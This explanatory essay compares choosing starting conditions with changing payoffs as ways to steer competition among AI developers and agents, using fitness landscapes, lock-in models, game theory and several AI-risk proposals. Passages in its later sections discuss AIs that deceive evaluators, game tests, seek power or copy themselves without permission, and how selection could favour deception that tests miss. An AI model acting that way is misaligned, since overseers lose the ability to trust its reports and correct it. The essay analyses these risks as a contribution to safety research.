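# Changing the payoffs of AI competition or choosing its starting point: two strategies compared

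## Starting points, payoffs and the landscape picture

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, investors, staff and computing power, which affects what they build and how carefully they build it. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, may later compete for work and resources in much the same way. People who want this competition to end well can try to change its payoffs or choose its starting point.

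People can set good initial conditions and rely on them to persist. OpenAI's founders tried this in 2015 by setting it up as a nonprofit with the stated aim of benefiting humanity. This *starting-point lever* includes founding values, founding rules and the choice of first leaders. Alternatively, people can change what competition rewards until the good outcome is stable, or is the only stable one. The European Union's AI Act attempts this by letting regulators fine developers a share of their worldwide turnover for breaking its rules, which makes some profitable conduct unprofitable. A *payoff lever* can be a law, an agreement between rivals or a defensive technology.

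If competition drives every developer towards the same conduct whatever its origins, good founding values only delay that outcome. A good start may be enough if competition can lead to several different stable outcomes, and it is usually easier to arrange than a law. Nobody knows which of these is true of AI, and people have to choose a strategy before they find out, so the two strategies should be judged by how well each would hold up in either case.

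### Wright's map of peaks and valleys

The standard way to picture the problem comes from evolutionary biology. In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright drew the possible gene combinations of a species as a contour map. Peaks stood for high adaptive value and valleys for low, as Dietrich and Skipper recount in *A Shifting Terrain* (2012). According to Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, Wright used a drawing partly because his mentor, who had organised the congress where Wright presented the paper, feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics without pictures.

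A *fitness landscape* gives each possible design or strategy a height equal to its success in competition. Designs that differ by one small change lie next to each other. More successful variants spread, so a population tends to move uphill until it reaches a *peak*, where every small change does worse. A peak's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which competition leads to that peak. On a *single-peaked* landscape, competition reaches the same peak from any starting point, but on a *rugged* landscape, which has several peaks, the starting point helps determine where competition ends.

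For AI companies, a design might be a list of practices, such as how long a firm tests a model before release, whether it publishes what it finds, and who can dismiss the chief executive. Height then measures only the firm's ability to attract money, customers and staff, so a firm on a very high peak can still be a danger to everyone. When people call a peak good or bad, they are judging it by a standard other than competitive success.

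Wright worried that a species could get stuck on a low peak. In a passage that Pigliucci quotes, he wrote that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but higher peaks may lie beyond the valleys, and selection alone will not take a species down into a valley. His answer was that a species often splits into small local groups. Chance pushes some of these off their peak, one of them reaches the slope of a higher peak, and migration spreads its genes. More than seventy years later, biologists had still not settled how often this happens. Wright also noted that a population can leave its peak when the environment changes and the peak moves. The payoff lever moves the peak deliberately, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed doing this for the whole long-run evolution of intelligent life.

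The map has only two horizontal dimensions, while Wright's own conservative estimate for a real species was about 9,000. With so many directions to move in, a population that appears on the map to face a valley may have a way round it. Pigliucci judges the metaphor deeply flawed, partly for this reason, and thinks it led biologists to spend decades studying how populations cross valleys that may not exist. The map is still useful for defining terms, but it is a poor guide to how hard a particular peak is to leave.

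### Why some landscapes have many peaks

In the late 1980s the biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues built a model in which the modeller can adjust the ruggedness. Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, set it out as follows. A design has $N$ traits, each of which is either 0 or 1. Each trait makes a contribution to fitness, and the size of that contribution depends on the trait itself and on $K$ other traits. The fitness of the whole design is the sum:

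$$F(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(s_i \text{ and } K \text{ other traits}).$$

The modeller draws the contributions at random. With $K = 2$, for example, each trait has eight possible contributions, one for each combination of three zeros and ones.

When $K = 0$, the traits do not interact. Each has a better setting and a worse one regardless of how the others are set, so competition can improve the traits one at a time and in any order. It always arrives at the same design, which is the landscape's only peak.

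At the other extreme, $K = N - 1$, every trait's contribution depends on every other trait. Changing a single trait redraws all the contributions, so neighbouring designs have unrelated fitness. The expected number of peaks then takes only a line of reasoning. A design is a peak if it beats its $N$ neighbours. Among these $N + 1$ unrelated values each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is $1/(N+1)$. There are $2^N$ designs, and the expected number of peaks is therefore

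$$\frac{2^N}{N+1},$$

the figure that *Local Optima Networks* (2014) also gives. For $N = 10$ that is 1,024 divided by 11, or about 93. For $N = 20$ it is almost 50,000.

Interactions create peaks because two changes can each do harm alone but good together. For example, replacing only a lock or only its key leaves the owner locked out, while replacing both with a better pair is an improvement. Suppose the old pair scores 5, either mixed pair scores 1 and the new pair scores 6. Then both matched pairs are peaks, and a process that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never get from 5 to 6. Company practices can fit together in the same way. A board's power to halt a product launch and staff's freedom to report problems to the board may each be of little use without the other.

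Biologists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) explain in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* that a landscape with several peaks must contain this pattern, but the pattern does not guarantee several peaks. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* reports that no local inspection of the interactions can guarantee them. This makes it harder to find out which kind of landscape AI developers are on. If no two practices ever interact like the lock and key, there is only one peak, but finding a few that do is not enough to show that there are several.

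Between the extremes, the similarity of the peaks matters as well as their number. When $K$ is small, the highest peaks share many traits, according to *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007), so a different start may lead to a different peak but a rather similar winner. Chen and Tang proved that when $K$ is a fixed share of $N$ and $N$ is very large, the landscape has an enormous number of nearly best designs that differ from one another in about half their traits. Close to the maximum, any route of small steps from one of these designs to another involves a loss of fitness on the way. At lower levels of fitness, routes without such a loss do exist if $K$ is a small enough share of $N$. For AI, the result near the maximum raises the uncomfortable possibility that two very different kinds of company could do almost equally well in competition, and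 that competition still could not turn one into the other.

Measured landscapes are rugged too. One large experiment that Chen and Tang cite found 514 peaks, of which only 74 were high. But ruggedness need not trap a population on a low peak. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* describes one example. Nobody has counted $N$ or $K$ for an AI company, and it is hard to see how anyone would.

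### What the start does on four kinds of ground

Suppose first that the landscape has only one peak and the peak is bad, perhaps because hiding risks from the public benefits every firm, whatever its other practices. Then open firms lose ground or start hiding risks too, and the starting point determines only how long this takes. A delay can still be useful if people use it to pass a law. But founding values cannot change the end point, so anyone who wants a different one has to change the payoffs.

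If the single peak is good, competition eventually reaches it even from a bad start. Either strategy can then do little more than speed this up and limit the damage on the way, and a clumsy change to the payoffs could move the peak somewhere worse.

On a rugged landscape, which has several peaks, the starting point can determine the outcome. Daniel Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* makes this point with a simple model of firms. A company's form at its founding affects its later form because where it starts influences which peak it finds. The founders only need to land in the good peak's basin, and competition then moves the company toward that peak and undoes small departures. Changing the payoffs can also work on a rugged landscape, by widening the good basin or removing the bad peak altogether.

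The remaining case is flat ground, where several designs compete equally well. The starting point lasts here too, but only because selection doesn't act against it. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) note in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* that in a finite population, one of two equally fit types eventually takes over by chance. In the simplest models, a type's chance of taking over equals its initial share of the population, so a trait that 90% of the population starts with has a 90% chance of taking over. New variants keep appearing after that, and eventually one of them also becomes dominant by chance.

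For a while, flat ground and a peak look the same from outside. A company whose founding values have lasted ten years may be on a peak, on flat ground where it has been left undisturbed, or on a slope and sliding slowly. Observers can tell these apart by watching what happens after a disturbance, because a population returns to a peak but not to a spot on flat ground.

### Path dependence and founder effects

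An outcome is *path dependent* when it depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. The best-known model of path dependence is in the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time, in random order, and never switch after choosing. Each technology improves as more people adopt it.

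A version with numbers shows how this plays out. Let each earlier adopter of a technology add 1 to what a new buyer gets from it, and let a buyer's natural preference be worth 9.5. At first everyone follows their own preference, so A's lead goes up or down by one at each arrival, as if on the toss of a coin. Once A is ahead by ten, even a buyer who prefers B does better with A. From that point every buyer chooses A, and the lead can only grow. The same holds for B if it gets ten ahead. The market ends up entirely with one technology, and if A currently leads by $x$ (with $x$ between −10 and 10), the chance that it will be A is

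$$\frac{x + 10}{20}.$$

This chance is 50% from a tie, 70% with a lead of four and 90% with a lead of eight. From a tie, the coin tossing continues for an average of 100 buyers before *lock-in*, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely than before.

Early accidents matter because returns to adoption increase. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur also analyzed the case where each technology gets worse for new buyers as more people adopt it, as hydroelectric power does once the best dam sites are taken. Buyers then move to whichever technology is behind, and the market settles at an even split regardless of the order in which buyers arrive, so the landscape has a single peak.

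In the numerical example, a head start of four adopters raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. A payment of 4 to everyone who buys A has the same effect, because it lowers the lead A needs for lock-in to six and raises the lead B needs to fourteen. A payment of 10, made from the start, makes A certain to win, and the payer can stop once A is ten ahead. If nobody acts until B leads by 100, a payment of 10 has no effect. Winning back the buyers who prefer A then takes a payment of more than 90.5, and winning back everyone takes more than 109.5. Both figures rise with each new sale.

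Arthur drew the same lesson for governments. Small subsidies do not revive a technology that the market has already excluded, large ones can drive out the incumbent, and a government with a clear favourite does best to tilt the process at the outset. Changing the payoffs can therefore depend on timing, just as choosing the starting point does. A late change of payoffs is expensive but possible, whereas a starting point by definition cannot be changed late.

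Arthur's favourite illustration was the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arrived at the layout in 1873 to stop the typing bars of an early machine from jamming. Remington built about a thousand of the machines, typists learned the layout, employers bought the machines typists knew, and other manufacturers followed. Economists have argued ever since about whether QWERTY is worse than its rivals, but its dominance is path-dependent either way. The side of the road a country drives on is also path-dependent, even though either side would work.

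A *founder effect* is the lasting effect of the first members' traits on a population or organisation. The biologist Ernst Mayr described it for species in 1942. If half the birds on a mainland are red and half are blue, and five of them at random colonise an island, the chance that all five are the same colour is one in sixteen. Their descendants will then all be that colour, without any selection for it, until a mutation or a new arrival brings back the other colour. Founders can therefore matter for a time even on a landscape with a single peak, because competition cannot favour a variant that nobody has.

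Organisations show something similar, though by other means, such as hiring and habit. Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting*, used company archives to study how entrepreneurs shaped Zeiss, the German maker of optical instruments, between 1846 and 1990. A case like this can show how a founder's influence is passed on, but not how often it lasts, because firms that survive for 144 years are unusual.

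### When the ground moves

The picture's main limit is that it suggests the landscape is fixed. Nowak and Sigmund (2004), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Biological Games*, object that populations change the landscape by moving across it. For example, being tall helps a tree when its neighbours are tall and would otherwise take the light, but in a low forest the same height is mostly a waste of wood. AI companies are in a similar position. Six more months of testing puts a firm at little disadvantage if its rivals also wait, but perhaps at a great disadvantage if they do not.

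Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, deals with this directly. A "peak" in a game is a stable state, in which nearly everyone follows one strategy and anyone who departs from it does worse. In an invented example, firms are either careful or hasty, and each firm's payoff depends on the rival it meets.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
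| **Payoff to a careful firm** | 5 | 0 |
| **Payoff to a hasty firm** | 4 | 2 |

Among careful firms, a careful firm earns more than a hasty one (5 against 4), but among hasty firms, a hasty firm earns more (2 against 0), so the game has two peaks. If a share $x$ of the firms is careful, a careful firm earns $5x$ on average and a hasty one earns $4x + 2(1 - x)$. These are equal at $x = 2/3$. If more than two thirds of the firms are careful, carefulness spreads until all of them are, and if fewer are, haste spreads until all of them are hasty.

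When half the firms are hasty and half are careful, a hasty firm earns 3 and a careful firm earns 2.5. This makes haste the *risk-dominant* strategy, meaning the one of two stable strategies that does better in an evenly split population. The risk-dominant strategy has the larger basin of attraction, as Nowak and colleagues explain. It isn't necessarily the strategy that leaves everyone better off. Here, firms earn 5 each if all are careful and 2 each if all are hasty.

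The starting-point lever in this game is to get more than two thirds of the firms to begin careful. The payoff lever could be a fine on haste. A fine of 1 moves the dividing line from two thirds down to one third, which makes carefulness risk-dominant but leaves both peaks in place. A fine above 2 removes the hasty peak, so that every starting point leads to carefulness. Game theorists have modelled a race to build AI in much this way, with safe and unsafe developers as the two types.

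The idea of climbing can be badly misleading. With the same numbers, if 60% of firms start out careful, hasty firms earn 3.2 and careful ones 3.0, so firms switch to haste. Each switch raises the payoff of the firm that makes it, but every firm ends up earning 2, less than any of them earned at the start.

Nowak and Sigmund point out that evolution in games can cycle or behave chaotically instead of settling, and then neither a good start nor a good peak describes what happens in the long run. Players may also change whom they deal with. Richter (2016), in *Dynamic landscape models of coevolutionary games*, models such games as a series of landscapes, each replacing the one before as the network of players changes. AI developers change their network when they sign an exclusive deal with a chip supplier or stop sharing research with a rival, and a firm that was on a peak before the change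 may not be on one after it.

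## Two proposals for the far future: changing what succeeds, or fixing a constitution early

The most ambitious case for changing payoffs concerns the far future rather than today's companies. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives two reasons to doubt that evolution will keep producing good results like consciousness, language and science. Evolution's good record may be partly luck, because on planets where evolution went badly nobody is around to notice. And traits that helped our ancestors survive, such as playfulness or even consciousness, may stop helping once technology changes what success requires.

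Bostrom describes two ways this could happen, both in a world where people can copy a human mind into a computer and run it as an *upload*. In one, uploads save effort by hiring specialised programs, at first for arithmetic, then for language, and in the end for decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals overtake the uploads that still do these things themselves. The resulting economy could be rich and very complex without containing anyone who is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but the winners are those who never stop working, so humour, friendship, art and sport disappear.

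Bostrom calls agents who keep consciousness and such pursuits *eudaemonic*, after the Greek word for flourishing. A small disadvantage is enough to marginalise them. If agents who only work start with 1% of all wealth and increase it by 4% a year, while eudaemonic agents increase theirs by 2%, the pure workers will own half of everything after about 240 years and 99% after about 470. The eudaemonic agents may still be alive by then, and no poorer than before, but others will be using nearly all the space, energy and matter that could have supported lives like theirs.

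Humanity has avoided this so far partly because people reproduce slowly and mostly don't try to maximise their number of descendants. Few men, for example, donate to sperm banks as often as they can. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and a population of them might double within days, so selection could work on them very fast.

This is the single-peaked landscape with a bad peak, where even a population that starts out 99% eudaemonic does not stay that way. Bostrom claims only that nobody has a good reason to rule this landscape out, not that it is the real one.

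### Keeping competitors out, or taxing them

Bostrom sees only two remedies for such a case. People could prevent purely competitive agents from arising, or they could change the fitness function, the rule that determines which agents multiply, so that eudaemonic agents do well.

Prevention relies entirely on choosing the starting point. Copying errors would not defeat it, since an upload can check a copy against the original before running it. But agents also learn, add new abilities and combine modules in new ways, and any of these changes can unexpectedly turn an agent into a pure competitor. Stopping all of them would take a frozen society that allows no experiments, which Bostrom thinks undesirable in itself. The starting population also already includes people who would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical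 way to remove them. Prevention can therefore play only a supporting role, for example through a law against building powerful AIs whose goals are hostile to human values.

The alternative is to tolerate pure competitors and change how well they do. A ban on outsourcing mental functions would be expensive, because outsourcing is by assumption the most efficient way to do many jobs. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds. Outsourcing would then continue where it brings the greatest returns, and the government could set the rate high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive without winning everywhere. Robots without feelings could own property and still leave eudaemonic agents better off, if they added more to the total than they took.

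Bostrom argues against leaving this to individuals who can spend their own income on a life worth living, because pure competitors might steal from eudaemonic agents or lobby governments for favourable laws, and would be first to reach unclaimed resources in space. Eudaemonic agents might also change their preferences, or have descendants with different ones. Even if a million people want such lives to exist in the far future, each can see that one contribution makes almost no difference, and may spend the money on something else.

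A country that adopts the tax alone can fall behind its neighbours. Suppose pure workers and eudaemonic agents own equal amounts of wealth in one country, with the same growth rates as before. A yearly tax of 1% on the workers' wealth, paid to the eudaemonic agents, makes both groups grow at 3%, so their shares stay equal. Now suppose a neighbouring country of the same size has only pure workers, no such tax and 4% growth. The taxing country's share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 28% after 100 years, and to below 1% after 500. The tax stops selection between individuals, but selection then occurs between countries. Bostrom adds that a government that foresees this may drop its policy long before its neighbour overtakes it.

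A country with such a small share may survive if defending territory is much easier than conquering it, but almost everything else will belong to someone with different aims. National AI laws have a milder version of the same problem when developers abroad don't have to follow them.

Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton* could run the scheme. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. A democratic world government would qualify, and so would a dictatorship, a powerful enough AI, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it cannot be selected against for imposing taxes.

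Nothing outside a singleton can correct it if it governs badly. By contrast, when an ordinary state adopts ruinous policies, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent, and leaves open what people should do about it now.

A singleton also has to last, and for this Bostrom relies on choosing the right starting point. If the singleton sends colonists to distant stars, where it can't easily enforce its taxes, it could give them a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. Payoffs meant to work for millions of years therefore need a safeguard that is right from the beginning.

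### A constitution that enforces itself

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether anything could stay fixed for that long. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Their claim is about feasibility, and they say much less about how likely anyone is to do this.

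AGI could remove several causes of instability in past institutions. Leaders died, soldiers changed sides, and later generations misread or rejected what the founders wanted. Foreign powers also invaded, ending Nazi Germany after 12 years. AGI would not by itself prevent invasion, so Finnveden and colleagues mostly consider an institution that already dominates the world.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), describes how a dominant country, company or alliance could keep the constitution it wants, in the following steps:

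1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give this AGI the power to do so. It might run the country itself. Or every military and police AI might follow the constitution, consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear, and stop anyone from building disloyal military AIs.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
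4. As the working AIs learn and change, restart the original from storage and have it check that they still hold their original goals.

The last step would be like consulting Madison and Hamilton, as if they were still alive, whenever judges disagreed about the US Constitution. MacAskill thinks two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way, provided each could verify what the other's AIs were built to do.

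The copying is the least doubtful part. Suppose each stored copy of a binary digit has a 1% chance of being wrong by the next inspection, and the inspector corrects any copy that disagrees with the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five, it is wrong about once in 100,000, and each further pair of copies cuts the risk roughly thirtyfold. Engineers have much more efficient codes, and similar methods protect calculations by running each step on several machines and keeping the most common result. All this assumes that errors occur independently. A meteor would destroy every copy in a building, so the copies have to be far apart.

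Values could still drift even if the stored data never changed, because an AI that governs has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its goals. For important decisions, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes starting fresh copies that have had no chance to drift, briefing them in different ways and letting them debate. Majority votes would remove random drift. If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could avoid the question altogether, at the extreme by stopping philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, but they have no argument that rules out every source of it. They also rely on someone having solved the problem of giving an AGI the intended goals, since perfect copying would preserve any hidden flaw in the original.

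A government would not need all of this at the start. It might entrench itself for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill's term for being able to keep this up indefinitely is *lock-in escape velocity*. He thinks a government can probably reach it already, before the technology for permanent lock-in exists, and suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may turn out to have done so for some of their values. That would happen if the United States won the race to superintelligence and AGI-enforced institutions then adopted its liberal ideas.

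Each stage must not only have a high chance of success but also make the next stage safer, even though the next one is twice as long. If every stage has a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting through ten of them, or about 10,000 years, is 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero with further stages. If instead the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance of lasting forever is about 81%. The US Constitution's two and a half centuries are too short a record to show whether the risk is constant or falling.

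The AGI-enforced constitution combines the two strategies. People choose it early, as a starting point, but it persists because the AGI makes attempts to break it fail. Like Bostrom's tax, it works only if no outside power can outgrow its enforcer. The proposals differ mainly in how much they make permanent. A singleton can change its tax rates when circumstances change, while a constitution that leaves nothing open to later votes or reflection will also preserve its authors' mistakes.

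### Whether values affect who wins

If several powers remain, early values last only as long as they make no difference to who wins. Finnveden and colleagues mention this condition when they suggest that their AIs might be equally good at gaining resources whatever they wanted them for. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called a similar idea the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that an agent with good values can copy whatever a ruthless rival does to gain power, then use that power for different ends. If this is right, values don't affect who wins, and the main danger to a good start is drift, which error-correcting copies and fresh restarts can defend against.

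In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts the assumption. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust that reaches a new galaxy may burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wants to use the galaxy, even just to make paperclips, can't copy this strategy without destroying the thing they wanted to use.

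Agreements don't help against locusts, because locusts like the race. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would rather spend less, so a treaty that both can trust makes both better off, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such treaties easier. Changing the payoffs by agreement therefore works only on parties who would prefer to stop competing, and the others have to face force or a penalty.

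Locusts are an extreme case, but Carlsmith lists several milder handicaps. Good agents may refuse to lie, or may have fragile human bodies to protect. They may stop to think about whether a strategy causes suffering while others go ahead. They may also spend effort ensuring that their successors share their values, while a rival who is happy for any successor to thrive can skip this work. Error-free copying would not always remove this last handicap. It preserves values perfectly, but a successor with a new and better kind of mind is not a copy, and checking its values may be slow and uncertain. Competition could then favour agents that take the risk.

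Competition doesn't necessarily eliminate everything else, though. Plankton have long competed for the same sunlight yet remain extremely diverse, partly because when one species becomes common, others benefit from specialising against it. Human kindness and anger at cheats probably evolved because they helped people cooperate, and people who cooperate tend to beat those who don't. AIs might develop similar behaviour for similar reasons if they deal with one another repeatedly, remember who cheated and have roughly equal power.

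Of these conditions, equal power is the doubtful one, at least for humans. Carlsmith expects AI to eventually do almost every kind of work better than people, and points out that cooperation among the strong has not reliably extended to the weak.

There may also be possibilities between perfect lock-in and a single inevitable winner. Agents adapt mostly to other agents, so several stable outcomes can exist, as in the game of careful and hasty firms. Early values could then have a lasting influence without staying fixed, much as animals still have body plans that are hundreds of millions of years old.

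Carlsmith largely agrees with Bostrom that the best futures would need considerable limits on competition, at least where locust-like values are involved, but discusses the risks at greater length. Someone has to decide which values are too dangerous to let grow, and a power able to enforce that decision could also bring tyranny or stagnation.

### Breeding AIs

A nearer-term version of this dispute concerns the AIs that companies build now. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will favour selfish AIs. He argued that AIs already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. He expects companies and governments under pressure from rivals to hand more decisions to whichever AIs are most effective, and he expects those AIs to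 be deceptive and power-seeking. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands AIs' influence at human expense, including a talent for helping people build AIs that are more intelligent but harder to understand.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. Breeders have often selected dogs for gentleness and obedience, and have killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Blind selection produces selfish animals, but under domestication the result depends on what the breeder wants. The usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AIs count as domesticated as long as people decide which systems to copy, release and retire.

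A domesticated AI can still be dangerous, as fighting dogs show, and an army may want its AIs to be lethal. But competition between AI developers need not make their products less safe. Airlines compete partly on safety, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics expected price competition to lower its safety standards. In both industries, regulators or customers made safety profitable. The reply to Hendrycks therefore relies on incentives that already work in other industries, and Boudry and Friederich concede that AI's opacity and wide range of uses may make it harder to regulate.

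Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that worked out what its breeders were looking for and pretended to have it would have to be selfish already, so its pretence can't explain how selfishness evolves. For selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the breeders noticing and selecting against it, which Boudry and Friederich have seen no convincing reason to expect.

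This deals with scheming but leaves out a simpler route, which one of their own examples illustrates. The genes of cocker spaniels spread because people find floppy ears cute, without any planning by the dogs. An AI's habit of sounding right to its evaluators could spread the same way, whether or not the AI is right or intends to mislead anyone. The people selecting the AIs wouldn't notice a problem, because they would be getting what they thought they wanted.

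Both sides agree that if AIs "go feral" and start copying themselves without human permission, blind selection takes over and Hendrycks's fears become reasonable.

### When AIs design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a situation in which humans decide how much computing power each AI's descendants get, while the AIs decide what those descendants are like. This puts humans in the position of a dog breeder who can choose among puppies but has lost the usual control over matings.

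In the model, program $m$ proposes program $n$ as its successor with probability $Q_{nm}$, and humans assign $m$ a fitness $f_m$, which determines how much computing power its successors receive. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ running in generation $t$, then

$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t).$$

People set the $f$'s, and the programs determine the $Q$'s. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, and a single step along it can change everything about a program. A designer, unlike blind mutation, can change two interdependent parts at once.

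Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program proposes only a slightly worse successor, fitness declines forever, no matter how much humans reward the best programs. Long-run success depends on the whole line of descendants, so a mediocre program beats an excellent one if it designs much better successors.

Harris then adds a condition called *η-locking*. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that any design reachable from the first program can have or approach.

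To see why, let η be 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness 2, and consider the group of all locked programs with a fitness above 1.9. Some locked line in this group has a fitness of, say, 1.95, and multiplies by that factor in each generation. Everything outside the group multiplies by at most 1.9. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less can't grow faster than that. An unlocked program may have a higher fitness, but at least a tenth of its offspring join the locked group, which leaves growth of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 outside it. After 300 generations, the locked line has gained on everything outside the group by a factor of more than 2,000. The same reasoning works for any dividing line between 1.8 and 2, so the average fitness must approach 2.

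The starting point matters in this model only because it determines which designs are reachable, and payoffs then determine which of those succeed. The population can cross valleys that would trap it on Wright's map, because locked copies preserve what it has achieved while other lines pass through worse designs on their way to better ones. This depends on the idealised assumption that a tiny line of descendants never dies out through bad luck, though a real one might.

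For someone who sets payoffs, this means that a handicap and a complete ban have very different effects. Suppose a less dangerous design is a stepping stone to a dangerous one. Cutting the stepping stone's computing power by 90% only delays the dangerous design, because a few descendants still reach it and then multiply. Cutting it to zero blocks that route, though there may be others. Lowering the dangerous design's fitness works even if AIs can reach it, provided that a better design then has the highest fitness.

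Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of a part it earns through real capability, $f_C$, and a part it earns by deceiving its evaluators, $f_D$, and that AIs inherit and improve the two independently. Harris proves that, with locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values. If capability can earn up to 10 and deception up to 1, the highest total is 11, which a program reaches only by earning the maximum from both. Reducing the reward for deception from 1 to 0.1 slows the process, but programs still end up as deceptive as the payoffs reward.

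Penalties can change whether deception succeeds. Suppose that a deceptive AI gains 1 if nobody notices and loses 9 if somebody does. Deception then loses more than it gains on average once evaluators catch more than 10% of it. But evaluators won't catch all deceptive AIs equally often, and those they catch less than 10% of the time still gain on average. A fixed penalty with a fixed test therefore selects for deception that the test misses, so the people running the test have to keep improving it.

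Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than on human judgement. AIs might still find ways to score well without being useful, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular. Harris also supports an upper limit on rewards. Without one, each generation can bring a new program so successful that it swamps all the earlier locked copies, and a large share of its offspring may be very poor.

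The AIs in the model don't communicate, form alliances or respond to one another, and a program's fitness doesn't depend on what the others are doing. The model therefore cannot produce the two peaks of the game with careful and hasty firms, and its conclusion that the starting point hardly matters follows partly from its assumptions. Harris also points out that high average fitness is not very reassuring if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

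The qualities people worry about most are the hardest to measure objectively. A computer can check whether a program sorts a list correctly, but no automatic test shows whether a mind is honest or conscious. Bostrom's subsidy has this problem because somebody has to decide which minds are eudaemonic. If human judges decide, the subsidy rewards whatever convinces them, and selection will favour minds that are good at appearing to have lives worth living. The builders of an AGI-enforced constitution face the same difficulty mostly at the outset, when they test the AGI they are about to copy. If it passes because it is good at taking tests, and not because it has the qualities being tested, later checks won't reveal this, since they use the original as their standard.

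## An AI race game in which both levers can be pulled

Companies racing for the same prize respond to one another, unlike the AIs in Harris's model. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race as a game between safe and unsafe developers, much like the earlier game of careful and hasty firms. The payoffs depend on how long safety work takes, the size of the prize and the risk that unsafe work ends in disaster. Changing these one at a time shows when the starting point decides the outcome, and how much the payoffs must change to override it.

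### The race and its payoffs

Two developers race to dominate a field with AI. A safe developer needs $W$ rounds to finish. An unsafe one skips safety precautions, works $s$ times as fast and finishes in $W/s$ rounds. Whoever finishes first wins a prize $B$, and developers who tie split it. In each round the two also share a smaller market payment $b$ for intermediate products, in proportion to their speed. Safe developers pay a cost $c$ per round for their precautions. Unsafe developers don't, but with probability $p_r$ they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned, including the prize.

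If no regulator is checking, a developer's average payoff per round is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | $\frac{B}{2W} + \frac{b}{2} - c$ | $\frac{b}{s+1} - c$ |
| **Unsafe developer** | $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \frac{sb}{s+1}\right)$ | $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W} + \frac{b}{2}\right)$ |

A safe developer never wins the prize against an unsafe one. The unsafe developer collects all of $B$ in only $W/s$ rounds, an average of $sB/W$ per round.

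Developers in the model learn by imitation. Each developer occasionally compares its payoff with another's, and the better the other is doing by comparison, the more likely the first is to adopt the other's strategy. This process requires many races, either in sequence or in parallel, so the model fits poorly with a single race for a decisive prize.

Han and colleagues concentrate on the case where the prize dwarfs everything else, so that $b$ and $c$ hardly matter. Divide the payoffs by $B/W$ and drop the small terms. A safe developer then gets ½ against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets $(1-p_r)s$ and $(1-p_r)s/2$. Developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when ½ exceeds $(1-p_r)s/2$, that is, when

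$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

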